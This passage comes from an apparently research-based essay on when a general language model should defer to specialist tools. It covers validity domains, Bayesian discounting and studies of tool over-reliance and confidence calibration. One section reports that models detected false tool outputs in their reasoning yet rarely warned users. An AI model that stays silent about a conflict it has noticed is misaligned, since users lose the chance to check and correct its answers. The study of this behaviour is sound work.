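| Heat capacity | 0.20, then 0.30 | 0.38, then 3.36 | 57.8, then 32.0 |

Llama was far worse than nearly all the specialists, both inside and outside the range. It slightly beat the random forest on the density of unusual molecules, but GotenNet's error there was only about a fifth as large as Llama's. For the dipole moment, GotenNet's error grew sevenfold outside the range, much more than Llama's, but was still less than half as large. If the two models' errors were unbiased and uncorrelated, which is doubtful, the Bates-Granger formula would give GotenNet a weight of 0.96 inside the range and 0.87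 outside, so how far to defer would hardly change.

Antoniuk and colleagues caution against comparing Llama directly with the specialists, since its training text may have included the densities of some test molecules. Their list of prompt wordings also gives density in units of energy and heat of formation in units of density, which can't have helped Llama if it received those prompts. Llama is also a small model from 2024, so the results are little evidence of how a current general model would do, but they show that a specialist can be the best source available even outside its domain.

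The general model's prior has a validity domain too. If a developer used encyclopedia comments to calibrate the general model's probability estimates, that calibration is as doubtful for gaming chat as the classifier's hit rate. A general model needs some evidence of its accuracy on cases like the current one before it prefers its own answer.

### A switch or a discount

Regulators often treat membership of the validity domain as a condition for relying on a prediction. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from Britain's Committee on Mutagenicity, recommends that a substance fall within the model's domain. The OECD's 2023 framework is more flexible. Under this framework, assessors should normally disregard the prediction if a substance is clearly outside the domain. If the substance is near the boundary or its membership is unclear, they should look at other evidence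 of reliability, such as how well the model predicts similar substances with known values.

A switch is easy to apply and audit. Its main drawback is that it discards predictions about the cases where people most want help. In the odorant project, the share of molecules inside the domain fell steadily as they became more novel, so a strict filter would mostly have kept the least novel ones. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses the density method of Schultz and colleagues more mildly, automatically giving materials outside the domain lower priority for compute-intensive follow-up calculations. That saves computing time, but if extreme materials also tend to be unfamiliar, the search may pass over some of the materials it is meant to find.

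The alternative is to discount the specialist's output according to the chance that the case is outside. Suppose a developer has tried the toxicity classifier on a small sample of gaming chat, where it flagged 60% of toxic messages and 45% of harmless ones. Let *m* be the probability that a new message is inside the domain. The rates to use are then averages:

hit rate = *m* × 0.90 + (1 − *m*) × 0.60

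false-alarm rate = *m* × 0.15 + (1 − *m*) × 0.45.

The general model starts, as before, by giving the message a 20% chance of being toxic, and the classifier flags it.

| Chance of being inside | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

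If the message is certainly outside the specialist's validity domain, the flag raises the probability that it is toxic only from 20% to 25%. If there is a 50% chance that the message is inside the domain, the flag raises that probability to 38%. The general model should change its answer to "toxic" only if it is more than 80% sure that the message is inside the domain.

The classifier flags 30% of all messages inside the domain and 48% of those outside, so the flag is some evidence that the message is outside. Averaging the rates takes this into account, whereas averaging the final probabilities of 60% and 25% gives 42.5%, which is too high.

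An alternative is a switch that trusts the classifier fully when *m* is above one half and ignores it otherwise. When *m* is 51%, the general model would estimate a 60% probability that the message is toxic, and when *m* is 49%, it would go back to 20%. The discounted answers are 39% and 38%. Since no one can estimate *m* to the nearest percentage point, the switch makes the conclusion depend on a meaningless difference.

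Developers often have no sample from outside the domain. A cautious developer can then assume that a flag is uninformative there, for example by setting both outside rates to 0.50. With *m* at one half, the new probability is 35% instead of 38%, so the choice of outside rates makes little difference in this example.

The calculation assumes that membership is independent of toxicity, so that toxic messages are no more likely than harmless ones to be outside the domain. This could easily be false, because people who want to get insults past a filter invent new spellings. If 40% of the messages in unfamiliar slang are toxic, the general model should start at 40% for a message it knows to be outside, and the flag then raises this to 47%, instead of the 25% calculated assuming independence. Being outside is then evidence about the answer as well as about the specialist. The connection is even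 closer in *BOOM*, which defines "outside" by the answer itself, so learning that a molecule is outside means learning that its density, for example, is unusual.

### Judging membership with another fallible tool

A general model can sometimes supply *m* by reading, since recognising gaming chat doesn't take a special tool. It is less likely to see by inspection whether a molecule resembles ten thousand others. For that, it will probably call a second program that measures distance or density, and that program can also be wrong. If trusting the specialist requires a check on its domain, trusting the check would seem to require another check, and so on.

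The regress is a serious problem for a rule that requires certainty about membership before deferring, but much less of a problem for a discount, which needs only a probability. Schultz and colleagues suggest storing the domain check's precision and recall and reporting them with each verdict, so that users know how much to trust it. Suppose half of all messages are inside the domain, and the check labels 90% of those as "inside", but also 30% of the messages outside it. A message with that label has a 75% chance of being inside. If the classifier flags the message, it has a 48% chance of being toxic, compared with 60% if the check were perfect.

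The check itself may be faulty. If there is a 10% chance that it is broken and labels half of all messages "inside" at random, the chance that the message is inside falls from 75% to 73%, and the chance that it is toxic falls from 48% to 47%. This second doubt lowers the estimate of toxicity by one percentage point, compared with 12 for the first. Further small doubts would change it even less, so the general model can stop there without having shown that every tool in the chain is reliable.

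A domain check helps a model decide whether to defer only if the check's error rates apply to the case at hand. To train and test a check, a developer needs examples from outside the domain. Schultz and colleagues created these by leaving out clusters of data they already had, and found that the method could fail when the data contained no distinct clusters. Even when the method works, the check is tested only on the kinds of unfamiliar case that the developer could produce, so a check that reliably separates steel from copper alloys may do worse with a material unlike either.

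The OECD's 2007 guidance says that a chemical can appear to be inside the domain and still get an unreliable prediction, or appear outside it and get a good one. It also says that domain methods can support an expert's decision but can't make it. The 2023 framework adds that when software assesses its own applicability, someone should be able to verify the assessment independently. A general model should therefore ask for the features, distance and cutoff behind an "inside" result, because it can't check the result without them.

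## Can the general model tell when the specialist is wrong?

Preemption and the total evidence view recommend the same answer in most cases. When they differ, weighing the specialist's prediction against other evidence works better than copying it only if the general model has information the specialist lacks and can identify when that information should change the answer. The broken leg case easily meets both conditions, but most disagreements are less clear, and a general model might have useful information without being able to identify when to use it.

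### Having information and knowing when to use it

A source can be less accurate than a predictor and still have information the predictor lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such information and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates each patient's risk from nine inputs such as blood pressure. The doctors' decisions turned out right for 55% of patients and caught 99% of the serious cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of the serious cases.

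The test pairs patients who have the same nine inputs and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors know nothing beyond those inputs, a swap should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and 2 would have made them better. The doctors must therefore have been using something the score leaves out, perhaps whether the patient was taking blood thinners. A developer could run the same test on a general model by pairing cases for which the specialist receives identical inputs.

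Extra information doesn't always lead to more right answers, though. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better on average. Among the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms labelled positive, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the healthy ones but missed 7% to 27% of the sick ones. In this group, each radiologist beat every algorithm on a measure that balances the two kinds of error.

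The number of right answers hardly changed. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms got 106 right, and the three radiologists got 107, 97 and 107. When the first radiologist answered "no", the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49%, which is useful evidence but barely enough to change the answer from yes to no.

An obvious rule is to follow whichever source is more confident. It can fail even if both sources are perfectly calibrated, as in this made-up record of 125 comments:

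| Comments | Toxic | General model's probability | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 15 | 10 | 40% | 40% |

Each source puts the probability of toxicity at 90% for 100 comments, of which 90 are toxic, and at 40% for 25 comments, of which 10 are toxic. Each gets 105 comments right by itself. The two disagree on 20 comments, all of them harmless. Following the more confident source labels all 20 "toxic", so the total falls to 95. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. Someone who had kept a record of the disagreements would answer "harmless" in those cases and get 115 right.

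*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from several sources into a yes or no. It proves that any such rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate source must in effect always follow the same source, except when another source is completely certain. Plenty of rules without this guarantee work well in practice. But the theorem means that a general model can't work out when to overrule a specialist from their probabilities alone. It also needs data on how the two behave together, or a good reason to think their errors are independent.

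### Agents that copied their tool

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested whether language models use any judgment of their own when a specialist gives them an answer. The task was to sort scientific papers into 40 subject categories. The specialist was a graph neural network, which predicts a paper's category from the features of that paper and of the papers linked to it by citations. The researchers trained the network and then froze it.

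The general model was Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, in sizes up to 7 billion parameters. It received up to 500 characters of a paper's title and abstract. It could query the network for a predicted category and its confidence, the probability of a link to a neighbouring paper, and a warning score, which the prompt described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. For comparison, a second agent could only look up the known categories of up to ten neighbours, and a third had no tools.

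The table shows the share of papers that the 7-billion-parameter agents got right, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours were in its own category. It covers 750 papers from five runs.

| | Under 30% alike | 30% to 70% alike | Over 70% alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Agent with the network | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Agent with neighbour lookup | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
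| Agent without tools | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Best of the three agents, in hindsight | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The agent with the network gave the network's answer 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group. In 83% of cases, it made a single call, took the category and did not request the warning score.

Larger models copied the network more often. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly use the tool. Agreement with the network rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

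To measure how much copying hurt performance, Wang and Vemuri compared the copying agent with a hypothetical selector that is given the right answer and picks, for each paper, any of the three agents that got it right. At 7 billion parameters, the selector beat the copying agent by 0.12, 0.18 and 0.22 in the three groups. At 3 billion, the gap in the last group was only 0.12. It was wider at 7 billion because the larger model was better at using the neighbours' categories, while the network stayed the same.

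Nobody has such a selector, so Wang and Vemuri tried gates that use only what a system would know at the time. One gate switched to the neighbour lookup when the neighbours' known categories were similar enough. It raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 in the last group but cut it from 0.29 to 0.18 in the first, and overall accuracy fell from 0.481 to 0.475. A trained gate used the similarity of the neighbours' categories, the network's confidence, the number of neighbours, and how far the neighbours disagreed. Its overall accuracy was 0.496, too small a gain to mean much. Wang and Vemuri estimate that these signals could recover only a sixth to a third of the gap between copying and hindsight.

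The 7-billion-parameter agent also copied the network on a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles about computer science, agreeing with it at least 96% of the time. On this dataset, the neighbour lookup beat the network 0.38 to 0.25 when few neighbours were alike, the opposite of the pattern for scientific papers. A rule learned on one dataset about when to distrust the network would therefore have failed on the other.

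### How much of the gap is real

A hindsight selector also gets credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a specialist answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly, and the alternative is a coin toss. The coin is right on half of the specialist's mistakes, so the selector scores 85%, a gain of 15 points, even though a coin toss carries no information. Lucky guesses are rarer with 40 categories, but the selector had three attempts at each paper, and the agents' answers were partly random. Some of the accuracy that the gates failed to recover was therefore probably luck, which they could not have recovered.

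Under a more modest standard, we know which of the three groups each paper belongs to. Using the neighbour lookup for the last group and the network for the other two would raise average accuracy only from 0.48 to 0.51.

The gates may be more promising than Wang and Vemuri suggest. Their estimate of one third comes from a rule that finds the 31 most similar past cases and picks whichever agent did best on them. On papers from runs it hadn't learned from, this rule scored 0.537, compared with 0.481 for copying. They use the rule to estimate the ceiling, but a developer could use it as a gate. The gain is uncertain with only 750 papers, but it suggests that a record of similar cases can help a system choose between agents.

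The experiment is also only limited evidence against the agent. The agent with the network couldn't use the neighbour lookup, which belonged to a different agent. Its only real alternative was its own reading of the abstract, which was much less accurate than the network in every group, so copying the network was the right policy on average. The prompt also told the agent to consult its tools before answering and to write exactly one line at each step, which left it no room to reason about whether the network might be wrong. It should still have checked the warning score, which would have taken only one more call. But the gates didn't use that score either, so it isn't clear that checking it would have helped.

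The models were also small and are now old. A Mistral model and an OLMo model of similar size agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, so near-total copying may be partly specific to Qwen models. Current frontier models may do better, although *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that models able to answer about nine in ten questions unaided still often adopt falsified tool outputs.

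These results give considerable support to defenders of preemption. The models that departed from the network did worse than it did. Mistral and OLMo got 32% and 36% of papers right, while the network got 49%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also did worse than its tool. All three would have done better if they had always copied the specialist's answer.

For a whole group of papers, the neighbours' categories contained better answers than the network's, and a system committed to the network would never find them. This is a reason to weigh the two, but the agents gave no sign that they could find those better answers unaided. For now, identifying the exceptions seems to be a job for a developer with a record of past cases.

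The evidence for deferring only inside the specialist's validity domain is mixed. The first gate was roughly a rule of this kind, and it worked well where its signal was reliable. Elsewhere it did harm, because similar neighbours were a poor sign of which source to trust.

### A weaker source that still helps

A developer with records of earlier predictions and outcomes can sometimes improve a specialist's forecasts by combining them with those of a general model, even one that is clearly the worse predictor. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, collected 4,974 questions about future events, each with an existing forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They asked four open-weight language models for probabilities without showing them these forecasts. The best model's average squared error was 25% higher than that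 of the existing forecasts after calibration. Yet combining the forecasts with the models' answers, using weights learned from earlier questions, reduced the error by 3.35%.

Their mathematics shows how this is possible. Let *d* be the model's probability minus the existing forecast, and let *e* be the existing forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best weight on the model's forecast, which equals the Bates-Granger weight if both forecasts are unbiased, is

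λ = −E(*de*) ÷ E(*d*²),

and it reduces the average squared error by E(*de*)² ÷ E(*d*²), where E stands for the average over many questions. If the model's disagreements have nothing to do with the forecast's errors, E(*de*) is zero, and the system should ignore the model however strongly it disagrees. If they tend to point towards the truth, even an inaccurate model helps. For example, if the two typically differ by 20 percentage points and E(*de*) is −0.008, the best λ is 0.2.

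The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. This makes sense if large crowds usually account for what a language model knows. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out zero.

They also found that showing the model the existing forecast before asking for its own roughly halved the value of combining the two. This is another reason to log the general model's answer before each call to the specialist. Past performance was better than stated confidence at predicting when the model would beat the forecast. A measure based on past performance ranked a case the model won above one it lost 68% of the time, while the model's stated confidence did so between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than chance.

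### Whether general models know their own limits

If stated confidence were more reliable, a general model could defer when its confidence was low and keep its own prediction when it was high. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each prompt, a model received between 30 and 1,000 molecules with their measured values, then had to predict the value for a new molecule and give a standard deviation for the prediction. Each of the four datasets had 150 test molecules. Eight conventional methods learned from the same examples.

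The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the answers. They found no sign of this in three datasets, but most of the models had memorised much of the fourth, which covers how well compounds dissolve in water.

With only 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than all eight conventional methods on every dataset. When predicting how readily compounds dissolve in fat compared with water, its typical error was 0.60, against 1.17 for TabPFN, a strong predictor for small tables of data. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. A narrow model given only 30 molecules isn't really a specialist, so a general model should check how much data a tool's predictions are based on before deferring to it.

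The models were much worse at judging their own predictions. Busch and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the models' stated standard deviations and their actual errors. This correlation is 1 if larger stated uncertainty always goes with larger errors and 0 if the two are unrelated. On the three unmemorised datasets it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. More examples didn't clearly improve the correlation. The conventional methods' uncertainty estimates were about as weak.

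Even a weak ranking of predictions by uncertainty has some use. On a dataset of antiviral compounds, keeping only the half of predictions with the smallest stated uncertainty reduced the typical error by 16% to 32% for the median language model, depending on the number of examples. For TabPFN, the reduction was 33% to 51% with at least 60 examples.

On the memorised dataset, Sonnet 5.5's stated uncertainties were also the wrong size. The typical error divided by the stated standard deviation should be about 1. For Sonnet, it was 0.42 on molecules whose published value at least one model could recite, and 1.27 on molecules whose value none could. Its stated uncertainties were therefore too large for values it probably remembered and too small for those it had to work out. On the other three datasets, the study assessed only how well the models ranked their errors, not whether their stated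 uncertainties were the right size.

Even if the general model could estimate its own errors well, that wouldn't be enough to decide when to defer, because a case that is hard for the general model may be just as hard for the specialist. If both models' typical errors double and the correlation between their errors stays the same, the Bates-Granger weights for combining their predictions don't change.

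*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) covers more subjects. Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. He calculated how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. The models ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 81%. They averaged 75% on applied and professional subjects, but only 66% on formal reasoning and on natural science, where many specialist predictors are used.

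Newer models have become better at noticing their own errors, though not steadily. Cacioli looked at questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. On those that Opus 4.5 also got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81, which is still high for wrong answers. The next two versions of Opus were no better than 4.5 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training models to judge their own accuracy may help more. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that stated confidence was essentially unrelated to accuracy in ten models. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to predict their own accuracy, confidence matched accuracy substantially better in all ten.

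### How using a tool changes confidence

Calling a tool can change how confident a model is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

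| Tool and question set | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used code. Xuan and colleagues think this is because bad code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model seems to become more confident in its answer simply because it has searched.

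The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The search questions were all factual and the code questions were all mathematical, so the subject may matter as well as the tool. Telling the untrained model to use code also cut its score on AIME 2024 from 12% to 4%, so some of its drop in confidence may come from its trouble using the tool.

Xuan and colleagues didn't test a specialist predictor, but on their account one should behave more like search than like code, because it returns an ordinary-looking answer even outside the domain where it is valid. If so, calling a specialist could make a general model more confident in its final answer just when it should be checking whether the tool applies.

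Researchers also trained search agents to state better confidence. The simplest reward gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers therefore both earned 0. The 3-billion-parameter model's calibration on Natural Questions became excellent, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, apparently because it had learned that wrong answers carried no penalty when it stated zero confidence.

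Their preferred reward removes that option. For a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1, it pays

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a right answer, and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. On a separate set of factual questions, the average gap between the same model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 35% to 37%.

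## Do language models weigh a source's reliability as they should?

A general model that can't spot a specialist's individual mistakes could still defer about as much as it should, by shifting its answers more towards accurate sources than inaccurate ones. Bayes' rule specifies how much more, so researchers can test a model by stating a source's accuracy in the prompt and checking how far its answer shifts.

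### Stated accuracy

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-option questions and counted how often each model chose a particular option, which could be right or wrong. They then added to the prompt that an independent predictor had picked that option. The prompt gave the predictor's accuracy and explained that the predictor chose at random among the three incorrect options when it was wrong.

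A predictor with accuracy *r* names an option with probability *r* if the option is right and (1 − *r*) ÷ 3 if it is wrong. The model should therefore multiply its odds on the named option by the likelihood ratio, 3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*). At 25% accuracy, which is chance, this factor is 1 and the model should ignore the predictor. Below 25%, it should lower its odds on the named option. The table shows the average changes in log-odds over 200 questions, converted back into factors.

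| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 99% | 297 | 7.0 | 74 |

If Qwen initially gave an option a 50% probability, a predictor no better than chance would typically raise that to about 94% by choosing the option. By Bayes' rule, a predictor's answer should count 361 times as much at 95% accuracy as at 5%. The actual ratio was about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

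Qwen's factor at 95% is almost exactly right, but Qwen gives nearly every predictor the trust that a good one deserves. It would therefore have looked well calibrated in a test that used only good predictors. Gemma gives bad predictors too much weight and good ones far too little. With 200 answers per question, the method can't measure the very largest shifts. This may explain some of Qwen's shortfall at 99%, but not much of Gemma's, since Gemma still chose the named option only 76% of the time.

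The comparison depends on the models treating the description as true. Someone reading the prompt might reasonably doubt that anyone would quote a predictor that is always wrong, and suspect a mistake. That could justify some of the models' response at 0% accuracy, but this reason is weaker at 25%.

The models put sources in a sensible order. In a larger test without stated accuracies, a professor's opinion multiplied the odds by about 47 for Qwen, a dog's by 11, and that of "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" by about 1.6. Both models can also move away from an answer. The odds of an option fell sharply when the prompt reported that a professor thought it was not correct. But the models seem unable to work out from a stated accuracy of 5% that the predictor's choice is probably wrong.

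Guo and colleagues suggest that training may cause this pattern. They trained a tiny model on artificial questions, then rewarded it for following hints from both an informative source and a worthless one. The model learned to follow both, though it followed the worthless source less. The experiment shows that such rewards could produce the pattern, but it doesn't establish that they did in Qwen and Gemma.

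In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence. They then asked again, hiding its first answer and showing it an answer attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree with Gemma's first answer.

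With two options, a model should change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than chance, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

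Labels on tool outputs have had little effect either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* attached reliability labels to web search results that the researchers had rewritten to support a false answer, and told six models to consider the labels. The models gave the false answer in 73.7% of cases when the label was 0.95 and in 71.5% when it was 0.10. The gap was slightly larger with the words "High" and "Low", at 74.9% and 70.3%. If the numbers are the chance that a result is right, the odds of it being right are 171 times higher at 0.95 than at 0.10. Models shouldn't always reject a result with a low label, because it may still be the best guess on a question they can't answer. But models in the study could answer about half of these questions unaided, so the labels could have had a much larger effect.

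### What a track record is worth

The length of a predictor's track record determines how far a run of new errors should change one's opinion of it, but a stated accuracy doesn't show that length. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations it is worth).

They used coin tosses, for which the correct answer is easy to calculate. A model sees the results of 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarised as a count of heads and tails, and then 16 new tosses. Across many such cases, Li and colleagues fitted the model's new estimate to

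*c* + *a* × (share of heads in the old tosses) + *S* × (share of heads in the new tosses),

where *c* is a constant. The weight of the old evidence is 16 × *a* ÷ *S*. An ideal reasoner who starts with a uniform prior has *a* = 64 ÷ 82 and *S* = 16 ÷ 82, so the weight comes out at 64, as it should.

The researchers asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows how much weight four of the nine open-weight models gave to the same 64 tosses.

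| Model | Written out, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Written out, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. If models treat a predictor's record the same way, one that reads "right in 48 of 64 cases" might stop relying on the predictor after a few errors or keep relying on it after dozens, depending on the format of the record and the wording of the question.

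Li and colleagues also tested how models use a source's report. The prompt gave the source's estimate of the chance of heads and said that its past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A model should discount the 55% source from the start and abandon it quickly if new tosses contradict it. When asked about the next 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B, of the six models run locally, did both. But if a source's report is uninformative whenever it is wrong, a model's estimate should rise by 0.55 points for each point that the 55% source's estimate rises. Qwen3-32B's rose by 0.82 points, so even this model discounted the source too little.

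Reasoning fixed much of this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the full list. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

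So a current model can probably weigh a track record properly if it writes out the arithmetic and counts correctly. Correct counting matters because the answers followed the written totals even when these were wrong. But coin tosses are an easy case because every toss is equally relevant, whereas some of a predictor's past cases resemble the current one much more than others.

### False outputs from tools

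Tools usually come without a stated accuracy, so a general model has to judge their reliability itself. *Agents' Overreliance* tested 14 models on this, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models answered 418 factual questions with a web search tool, summarised documents with help from a second language model (a "sub-agent"), and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers took genuine tool outputs and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

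They measured adoption, the share of cases in which the false content appeared in the final answer. They also counted adoption separately for cases the model got right without the tool. Adoption in these cases is an override, because the tool's wrong output replaces a correct answer the model could have given by itself. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption | Override rate |
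|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Sub-agent | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| Code | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the false output on 49% to 60% of those. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates between 33% and 40%. Most of these models have since been superseded, but the problem was not limited to small models.

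A high override rate doesn't by itself prove that a model trusts its tools too much. If a calculator is right 99.9% of the time, a model that always copies it is behaving sensibly. Its override rate is still 100%, because the rate counts only cases in which the calculator is wrong. Showing that the trust is excessive requires evidence that the model ignored something it should have noticed.

In *Agents' Overreliance*, models repeated the answer in their search results 13% of the time even when it belonged to a completely different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. They adopted wrong code outputs 25% of the time when the outputs were off by a factor of between 2 and 101 and half of them also had the wrong sign.

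Six models adopted false code outputs 40% of the time when the outputs came from a tool, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same outputs. The conditions also differed in what else the model could do, so the label "tool" may not fully explain the gap. The models could evidently do the arithmetic themselves, but often didn't rely on it when a tool had given an answer. In web search, where answers are harder to check, it made little difference whether the tool or the user supplied the false information.

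A fuller test would include cases in which the tool is right and the model is wrong. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 542 factual questions with verified answers. They asked each model for its best guess without a tool, then asked again with a tool output they had made correct or incorrect. So in every case they knew whether the model's own answer was right, whether the tool was right, and what the model should have done.

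The four instruction-tuned models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. When the model had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's error in 78% to 86% of cases. Rewording the instructions changed how often a model kept its right answers by 7 to 15 percentage points, which was enough to reverse the models' ranking.

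Following the tool was a reasonable policy for these models, even though it meant keeping only 17% of their right answers when the tool was wrong. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got only 162 of 540 questions right by itself. If a tool contradicted it on all 540 and was right only on the 378 that Llama got wrong, always copying the tool would give 378 right answers. At the rates Varlamov and colleagues measured, Llama would follow the tool on about 352 of those 378 questions and keep about 28 of its own right answers, for a total of about 380, almost the same as always copying the tool.

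A 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed correct tools 96% of the time and kept 21% of its right answers. This was one test of a compressed version of the model, so it is weak evidence about the effects of scale.

### Noticing the conflict and keeping quiet

When models adopt a false output, they have often detected a problem with it. In *Agents' Overreliance*, the visible reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic cases in which they gave the user a false output. It included the correct value in 73% and 64% of those cases.

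Models also seem to represent internally whether an output is false. Using the activations of three models, a simple classifier could tell false code outputs from genuine ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. This makes it harder to blame all the overrides on a lack of knowledge, since at least for arithmetic, the models had the information but it had too little influence on their answers.

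Models rarely tell users about these conflicts. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, the models warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content, or 1.5% when one model that warned unusually often is excluded. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 responses in which a model had followed an incorrect tool, and none of the responses acknowledged the disagreement. In a separate review of 100 conflicts, their readers generally preferred an answer that pointed out the disagreement to one that picked a side without mentioning it.

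Whether a model mentions that its own calculation disagrees with the tool's may matter more than which answer it gives. A person who is told about the disagreement can check the answer and correct a mistake, but has no reason to check without that warning.

### Remedies and their costs

*Agents' Overreliance* tested whether telling models to be careful helps, using three such instructions on six models. The table shows how accurate the models were when web search returned correct results and how often they adopted its results when it returned false ones.

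| Instruction | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% |

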